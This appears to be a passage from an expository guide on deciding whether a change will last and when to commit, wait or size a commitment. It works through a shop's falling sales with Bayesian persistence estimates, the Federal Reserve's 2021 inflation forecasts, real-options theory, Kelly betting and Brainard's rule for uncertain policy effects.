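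A known cause can also change S(t). If the agent knows that six weeks of roadworks are keeping customers away, low sales on day 30 are no evidence of a lasting fall, because a fall caused by the roadworks would still be continuing. Low sales on day 50 are strong evidence of a lasting fall, unless the work has overrun. The agent should therefore consider how reliable the announcer of an end date is, and include the chance of a delay in S(t).

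Related signals help if they carry separate information. Falling sales at other shops in the street suggest a cause that affects the whole street, and the agent can then ask how long such causes usually last. But signals that share a source are easy to count twice. Two independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the shop's probability from 0.30 to 0.79. If the second only repeats the first, as when two suppliers pass on the same rumour, the probability should rise only to 0.56.

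The base rate depends on which past changes the agent compares with the present one. The share of falls that last may differ greatly between all falls in sales, falls in August and falls after a rival opened. A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer cases. If a shop has seen five similar falls and one of them lasted, a 90% range for the base rate, assuming no prior view of it, is 6% to 58%. On day 10, those two base rates would give persistence probabilities of 0.21 and 0.85. An LLM agent with a failed tool also has to choose which past cases to compare, even if it has measured frequencies of permanent and transient faults, because those may come from other kinds of tool.

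The way a shop keeps its records can also bias the base rate. Suppose its staff recorded only the falls that lasted at least five days. A base rate of 30% from that record is the right probability for day 5, so an agent that uses it as the starting probability on day 0 counts the first five days twice. By day 10 it would estimate 63% instead of the correct 46%.

### How people misjudge change

People misjudge change even when they have all the numbers they need. In the first of Massey and Wu's three experiments, 40 people watched a computer draw ten balls. The computer began with an urn of mostly red balls, and before any draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The participants knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours, which ranged from 60:40 to 90:10. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had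 happened.

The participants adjusted too little to these numbers, as system neglect predicts. The researchers fitted a model in which the correct weight on the chance of a switch is 1. The participants' weight was 1.69 when the chance was 2% and 0.50 when it was 20%. Their weight on the colour of the balls also fell, from 1.78 with the least informative urns to 0.78 with the most informative. They under-reacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings, so the hypothesis predicts how people's reactions in one setting compare with those in others, not that they will over-react in any particular setting.

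Random error could produce a similar pattern, because when the right answer is close to 100%, most mistakes will be too low. Massey and Wu's second experiment ruled this out by using sequences whose right final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants showed it in most comparisons. In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have predicted blue once the blue urn became the more likely source. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most changeable setting with the clearest signals, they waited until it was 90%.

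Practice reduced system neglect only modestly in *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), where 240 students each completed 20 rounds in a single setting and learned the truth after every round. Participants improved in some of the settings with clear signals but not in others, partly because the best response in one round was often a poor one in the next. An agent that learns from one outcome at a time faces the same difficulty.

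In *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, Seifert, Ulu and Guha found a similar pattern outside the original laboratory task, among people who set prices before a possible change in the market. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, replicated the pattern while scanning the brains of 30 people. Activity in one brain network varied with how sensitive each person was to the quality of the signals, and activity in another varied with how sensitive they were to the chance of a switch.

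System neglect may be part of a more general pattern. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. They also use the movement of beliefs to detect such errors. If an agent starts from a correct base rate of 0.30 and updates properly, the squared daily changes in its probability should add up to 0.21 (0.30 × 0.70) on average by the time it learns the truth. A larger total suggests that the agent reads too much into the evidence.

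Massey and Wu's switches were always permanent, so their experiments measure how well people notice a lasting change but don't test whether they can tell it from a transient one. The forecasting task of Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen is closer to the shop's problem, and people made the same kind of error in it. In the shop, system neglect would mean reacting to a ten-day-old fall in much the same way however long transient falls usually last. The correct probability that the fall is lasting is 0.63 if transient falls have a half-life of five days, but only 0.38 if their half-life is 20 days.

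### The Federal Reserve and inflation in 2021

Expert forecasters with plenty of data can also misjudge how long a change will last, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did when prices began to rise quickly in 2021. In March of that year, its staff expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to rise from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.2% in 2021 and then stay near 2%. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025) report in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* that the staff raised the 2021 forecast to 3.1% in July and 4.0% in October, and the outcome was about 4.6%. The staff also raised their forecast for 2022, to 2.8% in January 2022 and 3.8% in March, when the Federal Reserve first raised interest rates. Total inflation peaked above 7% in the middle of 2022.

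The staff had reasons to expect a quick reversal. By July 2021, cars and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration in prices since March, and both increases had known causes. A shortage of computer chips had cut car production, and travel prices were recovering from the pandemic. Monthly core inflation then fell from an average of 0.55% in the spring to 0.25% in the summer, and the staff thought the worst was over. But the lull came partly from a new wave of COVID-19 that had slowed the economy. By the end of the year, monthly inflation had risen to about 0.45%, and a staff briefing in December described inflation as "high, broad, and stubborn".

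The choice of reference class also mattered. Since the mid-1990s, core inflation had stayed in a narrow range through large swings in commodity prices, and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan had only a small, brief effect on American prices. But in the 1970s, food and energy shocks seemed to affect core inflation significantly. Peneva and colleagues stress that the staff had no similar past episode to draw on, and an economy reopening after a pandemic arguably belonged to neither class.

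From the spring of 2021 to the autumn of 2022, the staff kept expecting the causes of high inflation to fade over the following year. When a change lasts longer than forecast, an agent can conclude either that it is lasting or that transient changes take longer to fade than it had thought. The staff mostly drew the second conclusion. In 2021 and especially 2022, they rethought how quickly the effects of mismatches between supply and demand would fade, and markedly raised the inflation they expected from those mismatches. Starting with a heavy-tailed S(t) would have allowed for long disruptions. The staff did consider worse cases, but these were too mild. Their March 2021 scenario for much stronger inflationary pressure had total inflation at 2.4% by the end of 2022, when it was actually 6%.

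Until December 2021 the staff also held their estimate of trend inflation fixed, which in Muth's terms is a gain of zero. They then let it respond to actual inflation, but it never went above 2.3% in their projections. Peneva and colleagues think this was broadly right, because the public's long-run expectations stayed fairly stable. They instead attribute most of the forecast errors to supply constraints that were hard to measure and predict, imperfect measures of how tight the economy was, and possibly prices responding more strongly to that tightness than the staff had assumed.

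By the end of 2024, inflation had fallen about 4½ percentage points from its peak, while unemployment had risen by only half a point. That fits the staff's view that much of the surge came from shocks that would fade. However, the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates by 5¼ points, so nobody can know how far inflation would have fallen by itself. In any case, the surge went on for well over a year, which was long enough to count as lasting for decisions about interest rates in 2021.

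Inflation has also stayed above the 2% target. It was nearly 4% in May 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), and that August Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed to "65 months of elevated inflation" (Pringle, 2026). This doesn't prove that the shocks of 2021 were permanent, since later shocks may have kept prices rising.

Economists still disagree about the causes of the inflation surge. Peneva and colleagues blame mismatches between supply and demand, and find that the staff's usual model would have predicted only a small part of the surge even with perfect foresight about unemployment, import prices and energy prices. They think it too bold to attribute most of the surge to any single cause. *Rethinking the Fed's Framework* (2025), from the American Institute for Economic Research, a think tank, stresses excess demand and criticises the Federal Reserve for waiting until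 March 2022 to raise rates, three months after its officials had publicly acknowledged the role of demand.

Another dispute is about the policy framework that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2020, after years in which inflation had been too low. Axios' *Fed's Powell* (2025) reports that the framework arguably made the bank slower to see how severe the inflation was. The Federal Reserve (2025) replied in its own review that nothing in the framework had prevented a forceful response, though it adopted a revised version in August 2025. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) describes five new task forces that will examine the bank's approach to inflation, among other things, and should mostly finish by the end of 2026.

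A better forecast might not have changed the Federal Reserve's decision. Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, note that private forecasters also missed the surge in inflation, but still expected inflation above 2% and very low unemployment by late 2021. Under a standard rule for setting interest rates, those forecasts alone would have justified an increase. The Federal Reserve held back partly because it had said in September 2020 that it expected to keep rates near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. Its policymakers also believed that a strong job market would do little to raise inflation. Romer and Romer cite Reifschneider's contrary estimate that earlier increases would not have lowered inflation much in 2021 and 2022, but argue that this would not make the delay reasonable.

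## Choosing whether to commit now or wait

By day 15 of a fall in the shop's sales, the probability that the fall is lasting is 0.77. That justifies cancelling the supply contract if the agent must decide today, but not if it can wait until next week.

### Deciding today or never

Suppose a commitment gains G if the change is lasting and loses L if it is transient. With a persistence probability of p, its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

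p > L / (L + G)

For the shop, this is 60/80, or 0.75, as found earlier. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. An agent that could lose as much as it could gain would commit at any probability above 0.5, while one that could lose nine times as much as it could gain would need a probability above 0.9.

At the shop's base rate and half-life, out of 310 falls that have lasted 15 days, 240 are lasting and 70 are transient. Cancelling every time gains 20 for each lasting fall and loses 60 for each transient one, a net gain of 240 × 20 − 70 × 60 = 600, or about 1.9 per fall. So cancelling now is better than keeping the contract for good. But the rule leaves out a third option, which is to keep the contract for the moment.

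### What five more days are worth

Suppose the agent waits until day 20 and cancels only if sales are still low. Half of the 70 transient falls end in the meantime, and in those 35 cases the agent keeps the contract and loses nothing. The other 35 still mislead it. Waiting has a cost, because in a lasting fall the shop pays for five more days of goods it can't sell. Put that cost at 1, as if the contract had 100 days left and cancelling saved 0.2 a day. The total is then

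240 × (20 − 1) − 35 × 60 = 2,460

or about 7.9 per fall. The option value of waiting is the difference between 7.9 and 1.9, which is 6.0.

Waiting avoids 35 mistakes that would have cost 2,100 altogether, or 8.75 for each of the 240 lasting falls. The five-day wait is therefore worthwhile unless it costs more than 8.75 per lasting fall. Even then, a shorter wait may be worthwhile. If delay cost 2 a day, waiting five days would cost 10, which is worse than cancelling at once. But about nine of the 70 transient falls end by the next day, so a one-day wait would be worth up to about 2.3. An agent that can check daily should therefore decide one day at a time.

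The table shows what happens if the agent plans to wait longer, still losing 0.2 a day. All values are per fall that is still under way on day 15.

| Cancel if sales are still low on | Transient falls wrongly treated as lasting, out of 70 | Gain per lasting fall | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 70 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Day 20 | 35 | 19 | 7.9 |
| Day 25 | 17.5 | 18 | 10.5 |
| Day 30 | 8.8 | 17 | 11.5 |
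| Day 35 | 4.4 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Day 40 | 2.2 | 15 | 11.2 |

The best date is about day 33. To find it, let λ be the rate at which transient changes end, and c the daily cost of delay if the change is lasting. Another day of waiting saves about (1 − p)λL and costs about pc. The agent should therefore commit once

p > λL / (λL + c)

provided that committing is still better than doing nothing. In the shop λ is about 0.139 a day, which gives a threshold of 0.98 instead of 0.75. The agent waits more than twice as long as the one-shot rule suggests.

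This result depends on how quickly the agent can learn whether a fall is temporary or lasting. If transient falls had the heavy-tailed durations described earlier, the best date would be about day 54, and the plan would be worth only about 0.2 per fall, so the agent would lose almost nothing by keeping the contract to the end. The example also assumes that the agent can see each day whether the fall has ended. If sales are noisy, the agent learns less by waiting and the gains are smaller.

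### Irreversible choices and learning

Economists worked out the principle in the 1970s for decisions about nature. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). In the standard version of the problem, a planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much to develop later. Developed land can't be turned back into wilderness, and the planner will know more about the value of the wilderness by the second decision. A planner who simply uses the average of the possible values develops too readily, because this ignores the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. The argument holds even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average result.

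Uncertainty and irreversibility justify delay only if the agent can also learn more by waiting, as the OECD notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If the shop's agent waited until day 20 and then cancelled without looking at sales, the plan would be worth about 1.2 per fall, less than cancelling at once.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two quantities that the literature calls "option value". Quasi-option value, a term that grew out of work by Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning to an agent that waits. In the shop's five-day wait, this is the 6.8 per fall that the agent saves by avoiding mistakes. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, common in finance, is the net value of waiting. Here it is 6.0, because the delay loses 0.8 on average. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that the agent should wait.

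The original results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen. When an agent can choose any amount and its benefits are not proportional, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour a smaller irreversible step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for an agent with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning one very unwilling to trade benefits today for benefits later.

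### Bernanke's rule and the energy cartel

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, used irreversibility to explain why business investment swings so much. The published paper is Bernanke (1983), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. In the working-paper version, Bernanke (1980) gives a rule for any irreversible project, which is to invest only if

cost of delay > P(mistake revealed next period) × expected size of the mistake

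For the shop on day 15, with a five-day period, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.11 × 60, or 6.8, so the agent should wait.

The gain from a successful commitment doesn't appear in the rule. If cancelling gained 200 in a lasting fall instead of 20, and waiting five days still lost 1, cancelling on day 15 would be worth about 141 and waiting about 147, so waiting would be ahead by 6.0, as before. Ruiz-Aliseda and Wu (2007), in *Irreversible Investment in Stochastically Cyclical Markets*, call this the "bad news principle" and regard it as the theory's central idea. Bernanke concludes that a project's expected profit is an unreliable guide to timing. It can be right to start a project with a small expected profit now and to put off one with a very large expected profit.

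In practice, though, a larger gain often makes waiting more expensive. If the shop's contract has 100 days left and cancelling saves 200, waiting five days costs 10. That is more than the break-even cost of 8.75, so the agent should consider only a shorter wait.

Bernanke's main example is a country that imports energy, just after energy exporters have formed a cartel that may or may not last. Each period, investors receive new resources that they can turn permanently into energy-using or energy-saving machines, or keep for later. Energy-using machines produce the most if the cartel collapses and the least if it survives, while energy-saving machines produce an amount in between either way. The longer the cartel lasts, the more likely it is to survive another period, and if it collapses, it never returns.

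Investors may have reason to wait, even though machines always produce something and idle resources produce nothing. For example, suppose an energy-using machine produces 100 a period without the cartel and 60 with it, while an energy-saving one always produces 80. The cartel has an even chance of collapsing next period, and if it survives it will be permanent. Investors value income one period away at 90% of income today, so an income of 1 a period forever, starting next period, is worth 9 today.

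| Choice today | Output this period | Expected value of later output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an energy-using machine | 60 | ½ × 900 + ½ × 540 = 720 | 780 |
| Build an energy-saving machine | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Wait, then build the better one | 0 | ½ × 900 + ½ × 720 = 810 | 810 |

Waiting wins although it wastes a whole period's output.

In Bernanke's full model, this produces three phases. At first, investors doubt that the cartel will last and go on building energy-using machines. Then the outlook becomes so uncertain that they stop investing. If the cartel survives, they eventually put all their saved resources into energy-saving machines at once. The pause can happen even in a richer economy. Bernanke imagines multiplying the highest output by a thousand, the middle by a hundred and the lowest by ten. Every machine is then worth more, yet investment may well fall to zero, because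 the loss from choosing the wrong machine has grown even faster.

The investors pause only if they expect to know more soon, so uncertainty that will persist whatever they do doesn't make them wait. An agent should therefore consider how much it will learn in the next few days, as well as how unsure it is now.

### Why entry and exit thresholds differ

Many commitments can be undone at a loss. In 1989 Dixit studied a firm that pays a fixed cost to enter a market whose price moves at random, and may also have to pay to leave. The firm does best to enter when the price rises to one level and leave when it falls to a second, lower level. Between the two, it does best to stay in the market if it is already in, and to stay out if it is not.

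The gap between the prices at which a firm enters and leaves a market can be wide. Suppose a unit costs 1 a year to produce, entering costs 4 per unit of yearly output, leaving is free and interest is 2.5%. A firm that expected today's price to last forever would enter at 1.10, which covers production and interest on the entry cost, and leave below 1.00. If the price has no trend but a volatility of 10% a year, Dixit's equations give an entry price of about 1.47 and an exit price of about 0.77. A brief rise to 1.50 therefore has a lasting effect, because it brings in firms that stay after the price has returned to 1.00.

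The shop's cancellation is permanent, so the agent needs only one threshold. If it could pay to restore the contract, it would need two. It would cancel only when the probability that the change will last rose above a high threshold, and sign again only when that probability fell below a much lower one. With a single threshold for both decisions, small changes in its estimate could make it cancel and sign repeatedly, paying each time.

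Modest costs of reversal seem to matter in real firms. *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (Baley and Blanco, 2024) models firms that resell equipment for less than they paid, and fits the model to data on Chilean manufacturers. The model matches both the pattern of investment and the response to shocks only with a discount of 12%, a figure inferred from how firms behave rather than from observed prices. A firm in the model neither buys nor sells equipment when another unit is worth less than the purchase price but more than the resale price. After bad news, it sells in steps to limit its losses. As a result, the effects of a shock to the whole economy are about twice as persistent as without the discount.

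Some evidence also suggests that firms delay commitments as the theory recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory's trigger price with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity, and found that this price explained both the size and the timing of their investments well. The managers could have made similar choices without solving the theory's equations, by using a rule of thumb such as demanding a high return.

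### The option to learn about past shocks

In Dixit's model the firm knows the current price and is unsure only about future movements, whereas the shop's agent is unsure whether a change that has already happened will last. Grenadier and Malenko (2010) model both kinds of uncertainty in *A Bayesian Approach to Real Options*. A firm considers an irreversible investment whose cash flows, the money it brings in each period, are subject to both temporary and permanent shocks. The firm can't tell which kind it has seen, so it updates its belief by Bayes' rule as time passes. Besides the usual option to wait for future shocks, it has an "option to learn" whether past shocks will last.

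A simplified case with one shock shows how the option to learn works. A project costs 100 and interest is 10% a year. At first the project would pay 8 a year forever, which is worth only 80, so the firm doesn't build it. Then a shock raises the cash flow to 12 a year. If the shock is permanent, the project is worth 120. If the shock is temporary, it ends at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average, and the cash flow drops back to 8. In that case, the project is worth about 86.7 when the shock hits.

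If the two kinds of shock are equally likely at first, the project's average value is 103.3, so a firm that had to decide at once would build it. A firm that waits briefly gives up income at a rate of 12 a year but saves interest of 10, a net cost of 2 a year. In return, it may see the shock end before it has spent 100 on something worth 80. At the start, that protection is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or 5 a year, so the firm should wait.

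In general, let I be the cost of the project, r the interest rate, λ the rate at which temporary shocks end, V₀ the project's value once a shock has ended, and p the probability that the shock is permanent. If V₀ is less than I, the firm should invest when the cash flow reaches

x* = rI + (1 − p) × λ × (I − V₀)

The first term is the interest on the investment, and the second is the value of the option to learn. In the example, x* is 10 + 10(1 − p). It starts at 15 and falls as the shock persists and p rises. When p reaches 0.8, after about 2.8 years, x* has fallen to 12 and the firm invests. It does so because it has become more confident in the cash flow, which hasn't changed since the shock.

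The firm can even invest while its cash flow is falling. Suppose the shock had raised the cash flow to 13, and it then fell to 12 over the same 2.8 years and stayed there. The firm would turn down 13 at the start and accept 12 at the end, because the threshold x* fell faster than the cash flow. In a standard model with a known process and one project, the firm invests when its cash flow rises to a fixed threshold, so investing during a decline would look like a mistake.

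This also explains why firms can react slowly to a shock, as Grenadier and Malenko find. Someone who saw the firm invest after nearly three years without news might think it had been slow to notice the shock. The shop's agent would look similarly slow if it cancelled on day 33, after a month of unchanged sales.

The decision also depends on when a project would earn money. A stall that can open tomorrow earns money from a temporary boom, so waiting means losing some income even if the boom won't last. A factory that takes five years to build gains nothing from a boom that ends in two, so its owner should care almost entirely about whether the change is permanent.

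Ruiz-Aliseda and Wu examine the same uncertainty for a firm in a shrinking market. In their example, demand for floppy disk drives dipped when rivals such as the zip drive appeared, then recovered, and went into final decline only with USB and CD drives. In the model, a market alternates between growth and decline, but any decline may be the last, and a firm can judge whether it is only by how long it has lasted. By staying a little longer, the firm collects current profits and keeps its chance of a recovery, but it gives up the interest it could earn on the money from selling its assets. As the decline continues, recovery looks less likely, so the firm may quit at a profit that would have kept it in the market earlier in the same decline.

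Investment during a decline can have a different cause. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, consider an investor choosing between a small project and a large one, such as a gas plant and a nuclear plant, when the output price moves at random. Around the price at which both are equally attractive, the investor should build neither. From there, the investor should build the large project if the price rises enough and the small one if it falls enough, and in the second case invests while profits are dropping. At some prices the investor would build at once if there were only one project, but waits because there are two. An agent that finds a new alternative may therefore have a reason to postpone a decision it was ready to make.

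### When waiting is wrong

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives a useful test for any delay. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the agent expects to make a better-informed decision later or the action to become more beneficial. Even then, the agent may lose the chance to act while it waits.

Suppose the supplier might withdraw the right to cancel at any time. On day 15, waiting five days is worth 7.9 if the agent keeps that right and nothing if it doesn't, while cancelling now is worth 1.9. The agent should therefore wait unless the chance of losing the right is above about 76%. On day 30, waiting five more days adds so little that a 0.6% chance of losing the right is enough reason to cancel. A small risk of losing the right therefore matters much more when the agent has almost decided than when it is still very unsure.

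A rival can also end the opportunity, for instance by signing up the only supplier who offers better terms. This affects the decision in the same way, except that the agent must estimate what the rival will do. Others may also draw conclusions from the agent's timing. Grenadier and Malenko (2011), in *Real Options Signaling Games with Applications to Corporate Finance*, show that a manager who benefits when outsiders think well of a project has a reason to invest too early. A manager who would rather they thought less of it invests too late.

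The best wait is shorter when damage accumulates. Suppose the cost of delay in the shop was 1 for the first five days after day 15 and doubled every five days, perhaps because unsold stock filled the storeroom and began to spoil. The best date in the earlier table would move from day 35 to day 25, so an agent that assumed a constant cost would wait too long.

Sometimes inaction is the irreversible choice. If a government delays pollution limits until it knows how much an ecosystem is worth, the ecosystem may be gone by then. If it imposes limits first and later learns that the ecosystem matters little, it can lift them, though it can't recover what they cost in the meantime. The agent should work out which course keeps more choices open rather than assume that doing nothing does.

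### When the agent learns only by acting

In all the examples so far, the agent learns by watching, but an agent can get some information only by committing. For example, the buyer of a company may discover the quality of its staff and its internal records only after the purchase. Bernanke noted in 1980 that learning by doing could make uncertainty a reason to invest.

*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) models an investor who buys into a project in N equal steps. The project's value is fixed but unknown, and is either positive (μ₁) or negative (μ₀). The investor watches a noisy stream of results and updates π, the probability that the project is good. Each purchase also immediately reveals a further stretch of past results. Income counts for less the later it comes, so waiting reduces the value of investing in a good project.

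The problem has to be solved backwards. At the last purchase there is nothing further to buy, so the extra information is useless and only the project's expected value counts. That value is positive when π exceeds K = −μ₀/(μ₁ − μ₀). With the shop's figures of 20 and −60, K is 0.75, the one-shot threshold again. At every earlier purchase, the investor compares waiting with

π − K + F(π)

where F(π) is the expected value of the remaining purchases after the new information arrives, in the same units. Tolonen-Weckström proves that F is never smaller than the value of the remaining purchases without that information. Each purchase except the last therefore pays partly in knowledge. The best plan is to make each purchase as soon as π reaches a threshold for that step.

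A small example shows the reasoning behind a pilot project. Suppose π is 0.70, a full commitment gains 20 or loses 60, and watching would reveal nothing more. Committing fully is worth 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 60, or −4, so an agent that can only commit fully or stay out should stay out. Now suppose that committing a quarter would reveal which case is true. That quarter is worth −1 by itself, but in the good case the agent can then commit the other three quarters and gain another 15. The whole plan is therefore worth −1 + 0.70 × 15, or 9.5.

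An agent that has stopped using a faulty tool is in a similar position. When an agent can learn only by acting, waiting has no option value.

Tolonen-Weckström's project has the same value throughout, so its old results are as informative as new ones. This would not be true of a company whose market had just changed. Its hidden records might show that it used to be profitable, but most would predate the change, and the buyer would still not know whether the new conditions would last.

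## Sizing the commitment

An agent can often commit in part. The shop might cancel a tenth of its supply contract, or order 90 items a day instead of 80 or 100. Whether the size of the commitment should follow the agent's confidence depends mainly on how the harm from a mistake grows as the mistake gets larger. We assume for now that the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

### Amounts and yes-or-no choices

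Suppose the agent must fix a standing order for a season that starts after any transient fall will have ended. Sales will then average 80 a day if the fall is lasting and 100 if it is not. Suppose also that the cost of a wrong order grows with the square of the error, so that being 20 items out is four times as bad as being 10 out. If p is the persistence probability, the expected cost of ordering q items is

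p(q − 80)² + (1 − p)(q − 100)²

This is lowest at

q = 80p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 20p

The best cut is therefore proportional to p. The agent should order about 87 items on day 10 of the fall, 85 on day 15 and 83 on day 20. An order of 87 will be wrong, since sales will average either 80 or 100, but it avoids the large errors that cost the most.

If every item of error instead costs the same, the expected cost is a straight line between 80 and 100, so the best order is always at one end. When an unsold item costs as much as a missed sale, the agent should order 100 if p is below 0.5 and 80 if it is above. Likewise, cancelling half the contract brings half the gain and risks half the loss, so if that is worthwhile, cancelling all of it is twice as worthwhile. Fixed costs also favour making the whole change or none of it, since a shop that moves only half its stock to a smaller storeroom pays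 two rents.

Errors in p affect the two kinds of choice differently. In the standing order, an error of e adds 400e² to the expected cost, so an error of 0.1 adds 4 and an error of 0.2 adds 16. With the contract, an error matters only if it puts the agent's estimate on the wrong side of 0.75. If p is really 0.70 and the agent thinks it is 0.80, it cancels wrongly and loses 4 on average, but an agent that mistakes 0.85 for 0.95 loses nothing. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) shows that, over many varied cases, the average cost of an error typically grows with the square of its size in yes-or-no choices too, so halving the error cuts that cost to about a quarter. The analysis excludes unlikely events with large consequences.

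### The Kelly rule

Treating the contract as all or nothing makes sense if the agent cares only about the average result, but repeatedly risking all its capital this way can ruin it. Suppose the shop's capital is 60, the amount it would lose by cancelling wrongly. On day 15, staking all of it would raise the shop's capital by a third with probability 0.77 and otherwise lose everything. After ten such decisions, average capital would be 37% higher, but the shop would have only an 8% chance of having any left.

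In 1956 John Kelly showed how to make capital grow fastest over a long series of bets. Let f be the share of capital at stake and b the gain per unit staked, which is 20/60 or 1/3 in the shop. Each decision multiplies the agent's capital by 1 + bf if the fall is lasting and by 1 − f if it is transient. Because these factors multiply, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

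Setting the slope of g to zero gives

f = [pb − (1 − p)] / b

The top line is the average profit per unit staked, or the edge, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds. For the shop it comes to

f = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is about 10% on day 15 and 49% on day 20. The agent should stake nothing until p passes 0.75, the same threshold as before, and everything only if it is certain.

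These stakes are shares of capital, so how much of the contract to cancel depends on how much capital the shop has. If the shop's capital is 60, the agent should cancel a tenth of the contract on day 15 and about half of it on day 20. If the capital is 600, a stake of about 10% is 58, so the agent can cancel almost the whole contract on day 15. An agent may therefore treat the choice as all or nothing when the possible loss is small relative to its capital.

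Betting the full Kelly stake makes wealth volatile. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. Starting from 1,000, the Kelly bettor finished with a median of 17,269, and a half-Kelly bettor, who staked half as much, finished with 8,043. But the Kelly bettor made no profit in 130 of the runs, compared with 46 for the half-Kelly bettor, and had 18 left in the worst run.

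Samuelson, an economist, objected that the rule is best only for someone who values money by its logarithm, and that no number of favourable bets guarantees a good result. Ziemba accepts both points but still defends the rule for long series of bets. A shop that will face this decision only once has less reason to use the rule, which for that shop is just one way to express a dislike of large losses.

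### When the agent may be overconfident

The Kelly stake is very sensitive to p. In the shop, each percentage point added to p adds four percentage points to the stake. Many gamblers therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

Suppose the agent estimates p at 0.87 on day 20, using a half-life of five days. If the estimate is right, full Kelly typically grows its capital by 4.7% per decision and half Kelly by 3.3%. But if transient falls follow the heavy-tailed pattern described earlier, p is 0.68 and the agent should stake nothing. Full Kelly then shrinks its capital by about 11% per decision and half Kelly by about 4%. Halving the stake therefore gives up less than a third of the growth when the estimate is right and avoids about two thirds of the loss when it is wrong.

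Some evidence suggests that smaller stakes help in practice. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* shrank the Kelly stake to allow for errors in the estimated probability, which improved results in simulations and on tennis betting data. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion*, note that sports bettors often overestimate their chance of winning. In the cases they studied, allowing for uncertainty about that chance also led to smaller stakes.

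The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* recommends staking less when the probability itself is uncertain. The main objection, from a commenter, was that a well-made probability already includes that uncertainty, so there is no reason to allow for it again. Aldous and Bruss distinguish between unbiased and calibrated estimates, which largely settles the disagreement. An unbiased estimate equals the true probability plus an error that averages zero. High estimates then tend to have positive errors, so when the agent estimates an 87% chance that a change will last, the true probability is usually lower. If the agent's estimates are calibrated, about 87% of the changes to which it gives 87% do last. The commenter is right about calibrated estimates, while the post's advice suits unbiased estimates that haven't been corrected for this tendency. Aldous and Bruss add that in preliminary work they found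 it hard to improve on Kelly betting by allowing for such errors.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the size of the correction for an estimated edge. If s² is the variance of the true edges and τ² the variance of the estimation error, the agent should stake

s² / (s² + τ²)

of the Kelly amount. When the two variances are equal, this gives half Kelly. The same factor converts the raw estimate into the best corrected one, so fractional Kelly on a raw estimate is full Kelly on a corrected estimate. An agent that corrects its estimate and then also halves its stake has allowed for the same error twice.

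In the shop, half Kelly at 0.87 gives the same stake as full Kelly at 0.81, halfway between 0.87 and the break-even probability of 0.75. For a gambler, the break-even probability is roughly the market's own estimate, so moving towards it makes use of what other people know. The shop's 0.75 comes only from the costs of cancelling and contains no information about whether customers will return. The agent therefore does better to work out what it is unsure of. If it thinks the five-day half-life and the heavy-tailed pattern are equally likely, p on day 20 is 0.77 and the Kelly stake is 6%, compared with 25% under half Kelly.

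The Kelly rule can also lead to stakes that are too small. In *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) identify many cases in which the stake based on a theoretical distribution is zero or much smaller than one based on a sample of data. They see these as missed opportunities. This argument seems less convincing for the shop, since a short record of past falls may not include a long but temporary one.

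### When the agent doesn't know how well its action works

The standing order only has to match demand. If the agent tries to change demand instead, for example by advertising, it may not know how much effect a given effort will have. The standard lesson from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) is that this kind of uncertainty calls for a smaller response.

Suppose the agent wants to close a gap of ε in sales. Each unit of advertising adds an uncertain number of items, with mean m and variance V. If the agent buys r units and its loss is the square of the gap that remains, the expected loss is

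(ε − mr)² + Vr²

The second term is the variance of the result, and it grows with the size of the action. The best amount is

r = (ε/m) × m² / (m² + V)

The fraction on the right is below 1 whenever V is above zero. For example, suppose the gap is 20 items and each unit of advertising adds 2 items on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that knew the effect exactly would buy 10 units. With this uncertainty, the fraction is 4/5, so the agent should buy 8. Buying 8 instead of 10 leaves sales 4 items short on average but reduces the expected loss from 100 to 80.

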